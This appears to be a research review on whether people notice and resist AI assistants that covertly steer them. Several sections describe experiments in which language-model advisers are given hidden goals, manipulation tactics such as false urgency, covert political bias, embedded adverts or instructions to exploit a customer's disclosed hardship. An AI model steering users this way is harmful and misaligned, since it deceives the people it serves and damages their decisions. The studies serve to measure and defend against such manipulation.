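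Looking for problems may also make people more alert later. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a tool that helps people look for bias in AI-generated images. Of the 17 participants who answered a survey four months after trying it, 15 said the session had changed their awareness of how AI might cause harm. About half had since looked for bias or harm in AI systems they used. One had previously thought only of deepfakes and misinformation, and now also considered how images could leave out minorities or reinforce stereotypes. The students who learned to recognise trick playing cards improved in a similar way once they had seen a few. But the survey answers are self-reported, and participants who found the session useful may have been more likely to reply.

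Shen and colleagues chose cases in which users did find a problem, and in most of them people could compare results fairly easily. For example, anyone could post a picture on Twitter and see how the software cropped it. An assistant that remembers its users may answer the same question differently for each of them, so if one user doesn't see a problem, that doesn't show that another user is mistaken. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that tests without personalisation can miss harms that appear only in use, and that current systems give people few ways to report or contest them.

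### The manipulation nobody reports

A lack of complaints about a tactic may mean that it is rare, that people like it, or that it works so well that nobody notices. Public reports cannot show which explanation is right. Flattery may dominate the discussion partly because compliments are easy to spot, while a user whose assistant steadily favours one shop may not notice anything worth posting about.

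Reports can also mislead about who notices manipulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 experienced users and 1,000 novices each receive the reply about lamps. Of the experienced users, 20% recognise the manipulation, and one in ten of those posts about it. Of the novices, 40% recognise it, but only one in 100 of those posts about it. That makes 20 posts from experienced users and four from novices. Someone reading them would conclude that experience helps people notice manipulation, although the novices were twice as likely to recognise it.

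People who use an assistant every day are plausibly more likely to post about manipulation, because they have more reason to join a forum about the assistant and know better where to complain. They could also post less if they find manipulative replies too ordinary to mention. To correct for either bias, researchers would need to know how many manipulative replies daily and less frequent users had each received, including those nobody noticed. They can know this in experiments where they give the assistant a hidden aim themselves.

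## Experiments in which an assistant covertly steers its users

When researchers give an assistant a hidden aim, they know whom it tried to steer and in which direction. They can measure how much it influenced people and how many noticed, and compare those who noticed with those who didn't. But few of these experiments compare people with different amounts of practice with AI, so most of the results are about users in general.

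### Advisers with a secret score

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make decisions with an adviser built on GPT-4o. About half chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The rest chose how to respond to low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend and criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one of which best suited the person in the scenario. The worse purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, an overpriced one with unnecessary features, and a cheap one that tied the buyer to a subscription. The worse responses to a personal problem were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

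Participants rated the options, talked with an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One adviser tried to help. Another had a hidden objective that awarded it 100 points if the participant came to prefer a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and none for the best one. A third had the same objective plus a list of manipulation tactics, such as creating false urgency and distracting from drawbacks. All three had the participant's results from a short personality test.

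The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the advisers with a hidden objective multiplied the odds that people would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight. If 30% of people would have preferred it anyway, multiplying the odds by five would raise that share to 68%. The shift reached 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. Adding the tactics did not reliably increase the shift.

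Most people still called these advisers helpful, and few mentioned an ulterior motive:

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: called it helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Personal problems: called it helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Personal problems: mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

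In the 2025 preprint, the researchers asked only for overall impressions, so people who mentioned an ulterior motive did so unprompted. For purchases, 11 of 38 people mentioned one when the adviser had the tactics as well as the objective, compared with 5 of 38 when it had only the objective. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

The tactics may have made the steering more visible without making it much more effective. Perhaps they persuaded some people and put others off. The adviser without the list had also been told to reason about the user's beliefs and weaknesses before choosing a strategy, so it may have used many of the same tactics.

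In a study of 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, according to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A user who judges assistants by how pushy they seem could therefore worry about one that manipulates less successfully than others.

### Suspicion that people volunteer

None of the 40 shoppers with the neutral adviser mentioned an ulterior motive, so every shopper who did mention one was right. In signal detection terms, people had some sensitivity but a very strict criterion. With a standard correction for a false-alarm rate of zero, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.7 and the criterion (c) was about 1.4 for the adviser with tactics. For personal problems, d′ drops to about 0.5. These estimates are rough because they rest on a handful of comments, and people may have had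 suspicions they didn't write down.

The persuasion knowledge model may explain why the two kinds of decision differed. When the adviser had the tactics, it diverted attention from drawbacks in 23% of its replies about purchases and 14% of those about personal problems. It used false urgency in 3% and 0.3%, respectively. People who have dealt with pushy salespeople could recognise these tactics. In conversations about personal problems, the adviser relied more on making the inferior option feel good, which is harder to distinguish from kindness.

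All the participants had used language models or similar assistants before. Most did not mention a motive, as the first half of the hypothesis would predict. But they may have noticed nothing, dismissed what they noticed as a quirk, or kept a suspicion to themselves. Sabour and colleagues remark that people often dismiss an AI's fabricated claims as technical errors, but they did not test whether their participants had done so.

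They also did not examine whether heavy users of AI were easier or harder to steer. People who trusted AI more tended to move slightly more towards the inferior purchases, though the trend was not significant (p = 0.09). For personal problems, people seemed to become easier to steer over the three scenarios (p = 0.06). This might mean they lowered their guard as they got used to the adviser, but there was no such trend for purchases.

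### Politically biased chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked people directly whether they had noticed a bias. They gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States each a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. A hidden instruction told some chatbots to answer as a radical Republican and others as a radical Democrat, without using words that would reveal this. The rest were neutral.

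Participants did two tasks in random order. In one, they used the chatbot to learn about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, welfare and veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot, and submitted a final version.

People moved towards the chatbot's politics even when these conflicted with their own. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. On the obscure topics, the liberal chatbot did not always move people further than the neutral one, partly because the neutral one also increased their support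 for the liberal causes.

A chatbot can steer people through what it emphasises, without telling them anything false. In the budget task, the biased chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one talked about vulnerable residents and a fairer society.

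After both tasks, Fisher and colleagues asked whether the AI models had been "biased in any way". Of the people with a biased chatbot, 54% said this was likely or definite. Counts in the appendix imply that about 17 of the 111 people with the neutral chatbot (15%) said the same. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.5.

This criterion is much less strict than the one in Sabour's experiment, probably in part because the researchers asked participants about bias. Truth-default theory predicts that such a question makes people more likely to suspect bias, since it gives them a reason to consider it. Politics may also put people on guard more than shopping does. Saying yes also does not show that someone had identified the bias correctly. A Republican with a conservative chatbot could have said yes because he expects every AI company to be liberal.

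### Does knowledge of AI weaken the influence?

Fisher and colleagues also asked people how much they knew about AI models compared with the general public. They conclude that people who knew more were less susceptible to the bias. Their analysis does not support this, because it tests whether knowledgeable people moved in a different direction, not whether the chatbots influenced them less.

For the obscure topics, their model has this form, leaving out the error term:

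change in opinion = b₀ + b₁L + b₂C + b₃K

L is 1 for people with the liberal chatbot, C is 1 for people with the conservative one, and K is 1 for people who say they know more about AI than most. A positive change is a move to the right. The coefficient b₃ is how much further right or left knowledgeable people moved than others with the same chatbot, and this difference is assumed to be the same for all three chatbots.

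But the two biased chatbots push in opposite directions, so b₃ can miss even a large protective effect. Suppose that knowledge of AI halves the influence of both:

| | Change with the liberal chatbot | Change with the conservative chatbot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows less about AI | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Knows more about AI | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If equal numbers of people used each chatbot, b₃ would be zero, and the researchers would conclude that knowledge makes no difference.

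The main evidence for their claim is a b₃ of −0.79 among Democrats discussing conservative topics (p = 0.01). This means that Democrats who claimed more knowledge of AI moved further left than other Democrats who used the same chatbot, whichever one it was. That looks like resistance to the conservative chatbot, but it would also mean that these Democrats followed the liberal chatbot's bias further.

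Testing whether knowledge weakens the influence requires interaction terms (K × L and K × C), which let the effect of each chatbot depend on knowledge. The full results in the appendix include none, and the analysis of the budgets has the same problem.

The result could also be a coincidence. The appendix reports 12 tests of whether AI knowledge made a difference, four for the obscure topics and eight for the budgets. Only the test for Democrats on conservative topics was significant at 0.05, and two more had p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. If knowledge made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.01 or lower about 11% of the time.

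Even with interaction terms, the comparison would not show that knowledge protected anyone, because the study did not randomly assign people's knowledge of AI. The Democrats who claimed to know more were also about six years younger on average. People rated their own knowledge, and such ratings are a poor guide to what they actually know. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their study can only suggest hypotheses because it lacked randomisation and the numbers were small.

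### Experts and frequent users

Task expertise might protect people better, since experts can judge an assistant's arguments for themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this at Anthropic with 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of how to identify cause and effect from data. The specialists analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. They made four decisions about the analysis, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists did not know that it had been assigned a side.

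Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent also made them much more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. Its preferences on the four decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

Most of the specialists remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

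It is debatable whether this was manipulation. The agent's arguments were honest and both options were defensible, so a specialist who followed it made no clear mistake. But the specialists might well have objected to a coin flip settling most of their analysis. The experiment shows that the agent had a lot of influence over specialists, but it doesn't show whether expertise reduced that influence, because it included no beginners for comparison.

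The radiologists in the medical experiments could compare a suggestion with the image, but these specialists had no correct answer to check against. The same is true of many decisions people bring to an AI assistant, such as how to respond to a friend.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports one of the few results about practice with AI. In the experiment, 1,500 people received advice on 30 kinds of decision from a sycophantic AI, which used flattering language and offered more reasons for whatever the user already favoured. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings. The effect was larger among people who used AI more often, and smaller when the researchers made the AI more sycophantic.

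Frequent users may have learned to discount the flattery and focus on the information, which would count against the first half of the hypothesis. Or they may follow AI advice more closely, in which case an assistant with a hidden aim could steer them more easily. The AI in this experiment had no hidden aim, so the result fits both explanations.

### Adverts in the answer

*GenAI Advertising*, a 2024 study by Brian Tang, Kang Shin and colleagues, is the closest experiment to the case of the lamps. They built a chatbot that worked personalised product adverts into its replies and tested it with 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the adverts and preferred replies with hidden ones, perhaps because a named product makes an answer seem more specific and therefore more useful. When the chatbot disclosed its advertising, participants tended not to click on the disclosure. Some asked the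 chatbot to change their advertising settings.

Almost all of Shi and colleagues' participants recognised the list of lamps as manipulative, but they could compare it with an advert-free reply, and the lamps had little to do with the question. An advert that answers the question is harder to tell from good advice.

Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two index funds, investments that copy the movements of a whole market. Both funds tracked the same index, but one paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

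This is stronger evidence about awareness than Fisher's survey question, because the researchers controlled what people knew. The choice also had a right answer that people could in principle work out from the payouts. Still, a disclosure works only if people read it and connect it with the advice. Some may have skipped it, while others may have thought that a bank willing to admit its interest was probably honest.

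### What the conversation gives away

Users see only the conversation, so they can detect a hidden aim only if it leaves traces there. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 language models with simulated customers to see how much the conversation reveals. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks the assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, the assistant cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

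Fourteen of the 15 models followed such instructions. Google's Gemini models promoted the company's option in 86% to 91% of their replies when told to do so openly. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which promoted it in 2.1% of replies or less, whatever the instructions. Because the same hidden instruction can work on one assistant and fail on another, users who switch between assistants may misjudge what to expect.

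Software trained on thousands of examples could tell with 79% accuracy whether a reply exploited something the customer had disclosed. General-purpose language models without this training averaged at most 62%.

Identifying the source of the pressure was harder, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. When the company told the assistant to conceal its goal, software trained only on openly pushy replies could barely distinguish replies with a company goal from replies without one. Given one of each, it picked out the reply with the company goal 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%.

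Most users have no such training, because nobody tells them which of their past conversations involved a hidden goal. Someone who has used assistants every day for two years may have read as many replies as the software was trained on, but without the labels, which is a reason to doubt that practice alone teaches people to recognise manipulation. It also suggests that a novice who notices something odd but can't say what it means may be describing the evidence accurately.

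### Recognising influence and resisting it

People who recognise that an assistant is steering them may not resist. Of the 38 shoppers in Sabour's experiment whose adviser had the list of tactics, 30 called the adviser helpful and 11 mentioned an ulterior motive, so at least three did both. Similarly, some participants in Shi and colleagues' interviews recognised manipulative replies but preferred them anyway.

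People have the same difficulty with websites. In *"I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it. It's Ridiculous!"*, Kerstin Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people about manipulative designs that push users into purchases, subscriptions or giving up personal data. Respondents were generally aware that such designs could influence them, but this did not enable them to resist. They also often recognised a design as manipulative but were unsure what harm it could do them.

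Fisher and colleagues seem to have found the same gap with chatbots. They report that people who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who did not. But the study did not really test whether recognition helps, because they added recognition to their statistical model as a single term with no interaction, as they had with AI knowledge. That term could have been close to zero even if recognition had halved the influence of both chatbots.

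Better analysis would have been of limited help because the groups were small. The group of Democrats whose conservative chatbot led them to cut education by 5.7 points probably had about 46 people, of whom about 25 would have recognised the bias. If recognition halved the cut, from 7.8 points to 3.9, a direct comparison of those who recognised the bias with those who didn't would have detected the difference only about one time in five, judging by how much people's changes varied.

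The researchers also measured recognition after the conversations, when the chatbot could already have affected it. Some participants argued with the chatbot, which gave it more chances to show its bias and to persuade them. If people who faced stronger persuasion were more likely both to notice the bias and to be persuaded, recognizing the bias could appear not to help people resist it even if it did.

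The opposite distortion is also possible, because someone who has come to agree with a chatbot may no longer think it is biased. The people who still call it biased would then be mostly those it failed to persuade, and recognizing the bias would seem to protect people when it was only a sign that they had not changed their minds. The survey cannot show which distortion was larger.

People may also have recognised the bias too late to resist it. They answered one question about both tasks after finishing them, and some may not have thought about bias, or realised that the chatbot kept returning to veterans, until they read the question.

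Experiments that inform people in advance avoid most of these problems, and they provide some evidence for the gap. The bank's disclosure did not change which fund people chose. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes a study of over 2,500 people in which biased writing suggestions shifted participants' views even when the researchers had warned them.

One reason for the gap may be that knowing about a bias does not tell people what they would have thought without it. A Democrat who suspects that the chatbot's account of covenant marriage is slanted may know almost nothing else about the subject. She could ignore everything it told her, but some of that was probably true and useful. To correct for the slant instead, she would have to guess how large it was. Changing her mind may not be a mistake, since a biased source can still give a good argument.

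The user who asked about light colours is better off, because she can ignore the lamps and keep the advice. If the assistant had steered her towards one explanation for why she sleeps badly, she would still lack a better explanation after recognising the bias.

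## Whether knowing more about AI improves judgement of it

People who understand how AI assistants work seem likely to be better at judging what the assistants produce. Most studies test this by comparing people who already know different amounts about AI, but those people may also differ in age, education or confidence. Rismani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to learn different things about an assistant.

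### A lesson in how a writing assistant works

The researchers recruited 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant worked, for example that a language model produces a set of suggestions and the program filters them before showing any. The second group showed in a short quiz that they knew more about how the assistant worked.

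Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed a key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had planted a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions, and they expected the better-informed group to accept fewer of the flawed ones.

The better-informed group's finished letters had more errors per word. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen letter from this group would have a higher error rate than one from the other group about two times in three. The better-informed writers also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

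In interviews, most people in both groups said they had noticed errors in the suggestions. Some avoided the faulty suggestions, and others accepted them and corrected the errors afterwards. The better-informed group therefore probably differed from the other in how it acted on errors rather than in whether it noticed them, although someone can know that an assistant makes mistakes and still miss a particular one.

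A much larger experiment also found that people leave an AI's errors uncorrected for reasons other than failing to see them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an annotation task in which 2,784 people were given suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The longer video may have given people a more favourable attitude to the writing assistant. Those who watched it rated the assistant as easier to use, though this difference was not significant after Rismani and colleagues allowed for multiple tests.

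The experiment has several weaknesses. With 24 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 0.1 to 1.2 standard deviations. In an earlier pilot with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction, with errors in 11% of the suggestions that better-informed people accepted and 22% of those the others accepted. The analysis of faulty suggestions was exploratory, and it found a significant difference in the number accepted per word but not in the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty (p = 0.08). The number per word can rise because people accept more suggestions of every kind.

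The groups also differed in their share of native English speakers, which was 66.7% among people who saw the short video and 41.7% among those who saw the long one. The researchers found no sign that this explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but the sample was so small that they could easily have missed an effect. The count of errors in the finished letters is even less reliable, because it included mistakes people typed themselves.

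More importantly, spelling mistakes aren't manipulation. Anyone who knows English can spot and correct a misspelled word without knowing why the assistant produced it. The longer video also focused on how the assistant produced suggestions rather than how it might fail. Learning that the program filtered its suggestions may even have made them seem more reliable. So the experiment gives a reason to doubt that technical explanations make people more careful, but it is weak evidence that they make people careless.

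### Judging one's own work

Knowledge of AI could also mislead people about how well they are using it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments that Fernandes and colleagues published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In the first, 246 people used a language model to solve logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a reference group but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

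People who do worst on such tests without AI tend to overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. This pattern largely disappeared when people used AI, and overestimation was common among both weak and strong performers. Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their scores less accurately.

When people rate their own AI literacy, the link between literacy and overconfidence may partly reflect general confidence, so it doesn't necessarily mean that learning about AI makes people overconfident. But if the link is real, experienced users who overestimate how well they work with an assistant will have less reason to wonder whether it is misleading them.

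Using AI does not always distort how people judge their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six test questions they had answered correctly. On average, people underestimated their scores by 0.53 questions in the group with an ordinary AI assistant and by 0.93 in the group without AI. The researchers also measured whether people were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.70 with AI and 0.75 without. Neither measure differed significantly across the study's five groups.

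Koch also describes an experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people explanations from a language model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that needless length is not harmless. A regular user who is tired of long answers may still find them more convincing than short ones.

### The claimed peak at moderate knowledge

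Haritz and colleagues write that novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very frequent users may rely on AI too much. They cite *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* (Alruwaili, Alasmari and colleagues, 2025) for this pattern. If the pattern holds, judgement would improve with experience at first and then get worse, which would fit the first half of the hypothesis quite well.

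Alruwaili and colleagues asked 400 people how familiar they were with AI and how confident they were that it could make simple decisions, make complex decisions and recall information. People who were more familiar with AI were more confident in it. But the survey did not measure how well AI performed these tasks, as the researchers acknowledge, so it cannot show whose confidence was justified or whether knowing more about AI improves judgement of it.

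A better-known curve does rise and fall, but it describes reliance and not calibration. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After most answers, a supposed AI system or human analyst recommended an answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong, and people could change theirs. The researchers also scored each person's knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it from news and conversation, and their experience with programming and AI applications. They then estimated how likely people were to change their answer after advice from the AI:

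| Measure of AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a moderate background in AI rely on it too much, while those with the strongest background rely on it about the right amount. Haritz and colleagues say nearly the reverse. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not in itself a mistake, and the curve alone supports neither account.

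The researchers also compared good changes, from a wrong answer to a right one, with bad changes in the opposite direction. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, the share of good changes rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. If half of someone's first answers are wrong, following the advice blindly should produce about 50% good changes. So in this group, judgement seems to have improved with AI background rather than peaking at a middle level.

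The fall in reliance at the top of the scale is also less certain than it looks, because few people had very high scores. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. According to the published coefficients, the combined curve peaks at a score of about 0.42 out of 1, and at least three quarters of the participants scored below that. The 16% figure appears to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background.

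The survey took place in 2022, when few people had held long conversations with a language model, so this "experience" was also different from that of people who use AI assistants daily.

### Cadets who followed less bad advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets had more AI background, averaging 0.41 on the combined scale against 0.25 for the comparison group. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0% of the time.

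The study's analysis suggests that knowing about AI was not what protected the cadets. They still followed less of the bad advice when the researchers controlled for AI background, practice scores, attitudes to AI, age and sex, and AI background made no detectable difference. Something else may have protected them, such as their training in high-stakes decisions or the selection process that got them into West Point. The two surveys were also three years apart.

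The cadets may also have been more reluctant to change their minds. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, which would suggest that the cadets were no more reluctant than the other group. But they analysed about as many rounds as the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so these percentages probably include many rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

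The cadets' use of information about their adviser's reliability is better evidence of good judgement. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been extensively tested, but only 4.6% of the time when testing was supposedly still under way. The comparison group changed their answer at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the comparison group but also more worried about its dangers. They were less likely to believe it was more accurate than humans, and much less likely to call it sinister. They expected errors more than bad intentions, which suits a task in which the adviser is sometimes wrong. This attitude might serve them less well with an assistant that gets its facts right but steers them towards one shop.

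### Whether using AI corrects beliefs about it

Some people might learn about AI by using it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested this with short tasks such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average. When other participants did the tasks, those with the chatbot were only 7.5 seconds faster than those without it, and about 10 seconds slower on the easier tasks.

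People predicted quite accurately how long the tasks would take them alone, but they expected the tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, when they took 86. Writing the prompt took longer than reading and using the reply, even though people copied 41% of their prompts straight from the instructions.

In a further experiment with 592 people, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two without it. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. This brief experience also apparently made their beliefs about speed less accurate. They were less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI for the easy tasks took about seven seconds longer.

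A likely reason is that they couldn't compare how long the task took with and without AI. The timer was hidden, and nobody did the same task both ways. People who use an assistant every day have the same problem, because they seldom write the same email twice to see which way is quicker.

The results count against the idea that people's beliefs about AI become more accurate just because they use it. However, two tasks in one session are a poor substitute for months of practice, and people may have kept using the chatbot out of habit. They also judged how much time the chatbot saved, not how honest it was.

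### Beliefs about an assistant's motives

Unlike these studies, an older experiment gave people a description of what an assistant might be trying to achieve. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot. The researchers first told some participants that the chatbot had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and the rest that it had no motives. Some participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and others to a much simpler program that followed fixed rules.

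People who thought the chatbot was caring found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, although the researchers had changed only the description. The effect was stronger with GPT-3. The conversations could also reinforce these beliefs, because people who expected kindness tended to write more warmly and the chatbot replied in the same tone.

People were much less likely to accept a negative description of the chatbot than a positive one. Of those told that it was caring, 88% came to see it that way, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative did. The other 56% seem to have trusted their own impression of a friendly conversation. They were arguably right, because the researchers had not given the chatbot a manipulative aim.

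The experiment therefore shows that beliefs about motives can change how people interpret the same behaviour, which is the second step of detection. It can't show whether such beliefs help people tell manipulation from kindness, because it included no manipulation. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with some chatbots that manipulate people, preferably using current models.

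### How models work, how they fail and whom they serve

Lee and See distinguish between a machine's process, performance and purpose, which helps to sort these results. A user can know how an assistant works, how it fails or whose interests it may serve, and each kind of knowledge would help with different problems.

Knowing how an assistant works has the weakest evidence for improving judgement of it. It did not make Rismani's participants more careful, and the students who learned why a camouflage detector made mistakes trusted it even when they shouldn't have. One reason may be that such explanations are usually too general. For example, knowing that a language model produces likely continuations of a text can't help anyone tell whether it is giving good advice about bedroom lighting or promoting lamps, because it produces both replies that way.

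Knowing how models fail seems more useful, at least against errors. Haritz and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Chiang and Yin in which lessons about machine learning led people to rely on a model when it performed well and hold back when its output was uncertain or flawed. The cadets' response to information about testing also supports this. But the knowledge has to be specific, because clinicians who learned only that an X-ray system was unreliable still followed its wrong advice. Knowing about errors also does little to protect people from manipulation that uses only true statements.

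Knowing whose interests an assistant may serve should help users most in noticing manipulation, because it gives them an explanation for odd behaviour other than "AI does odd things". The other two kinds of knowledge do not reliably do this.

But this argument is mostly theoretical, and the experiments so far are discouraging. Many of Pataranutaporn's participants did not accept what they were told about the chatbot's motives, and telling investors about a bank's financial interest did not improve their choice of fund. The fact that companies want to make money is probably too general to help users, since it applies to nearly every assistant. Knowing that a particular shop pays for recommendations could help them more.

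## Whether onboarding and training improve detection

Most users will never learn whether a shop pays for their assistant's recommendations, but they could learn what paid recommendations tend to look like. The assistant's maker could teach them during onboarding, the short introduction for new users. Employers and schools could also teach them. The training might explain how the assistant works, let people experience its failures, or teach them to recognise manipulative tactics.

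Explaining how the assistant works has the weakest record, since people who watched a longer video about their writing assistant ended up with more errors in their letters. Haritz and colleagues propose more thorough lessons for schools. Students might sort animal cards by features, draw their sorting rules as a decision tree, and then write the rules as a program. They would start with a ready-made model, modify it, and then build their own. Haritz and colleagues argue that students who understand a model this well can put its errors in context and trust it about as much as it deserves.

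Haritz and colleagues' argument rests on earlier research into learning and trust. A program that sorts animals gives students no practice with a system that serves someone else. The researchers cite a review of 133 school activities on machine learning, of which only about 3% covered both the technical and the societal side of the same algorithm.

### Meeting a machine's failures

A group in Berlin ran the best-known experiments on failure training, using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid names the fault and suggests a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which are always accurate.

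Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people on this system. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were told only that it might fail. In the later test, the first group checked the aid more thoroughly, though still not completely. Five of the 24 participants (about 21%) followed a wrong diagnosis, and they had generally checked less than the others. With so few cases, the experiment could not show whether seeing wrong diagnoses in training also made people less likely to follow one.

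Earlier work by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's group had suggested that practice with wrong diagnoses did not make people more watchful when the aid reported no fault. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, the three therefore tried practice with missed faults instead. They warned all participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. The test included two more missed faults and, at the end, a wrong diagnosis.

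| Error in the test | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning had little effect until the aid failed. After the aid missed one fault, people who had only been warned did almost as well as those who had practised with missed faults. But that practice did not help anyone catch the aid's wrong diagnosis. In a similar experiment, 45 people returned a week after their training, and those who had practised with missed faults again relied very heavily on the aid's wrong diagnoses.

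This casts doubt on the idea that people learn to notice manipulation by using AI assistants every day. If failure training is as specific as these experiments suggest, finding invented references will not prepare them to notice a biased recommendation.

Experiencing an automated aid's wrong diagnosis can help people catch a later one. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave half of 88 engineering students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After a run of correct diagnoses, everyone received a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students without the early failure followed it (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one (5%). This qualifies the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. However, the numbers are small, and Fisher's exact test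 gives a p-value only just under 0.05.

The early failure also had a lasting effect on how much students checked. Their trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they went on checking 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% in the other group. However, four of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every necessary reading and could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low.

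More practice without failures did not make students more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, at least within a few hours. Among students who had not experienced an early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. This counts slightly against the first half of the hypothesis.

People using an AI assistant have no source that is always right to check it against. Training that shows them the assistant's failures might make them check more often, but they also need to know what to look for.

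### Inoculation

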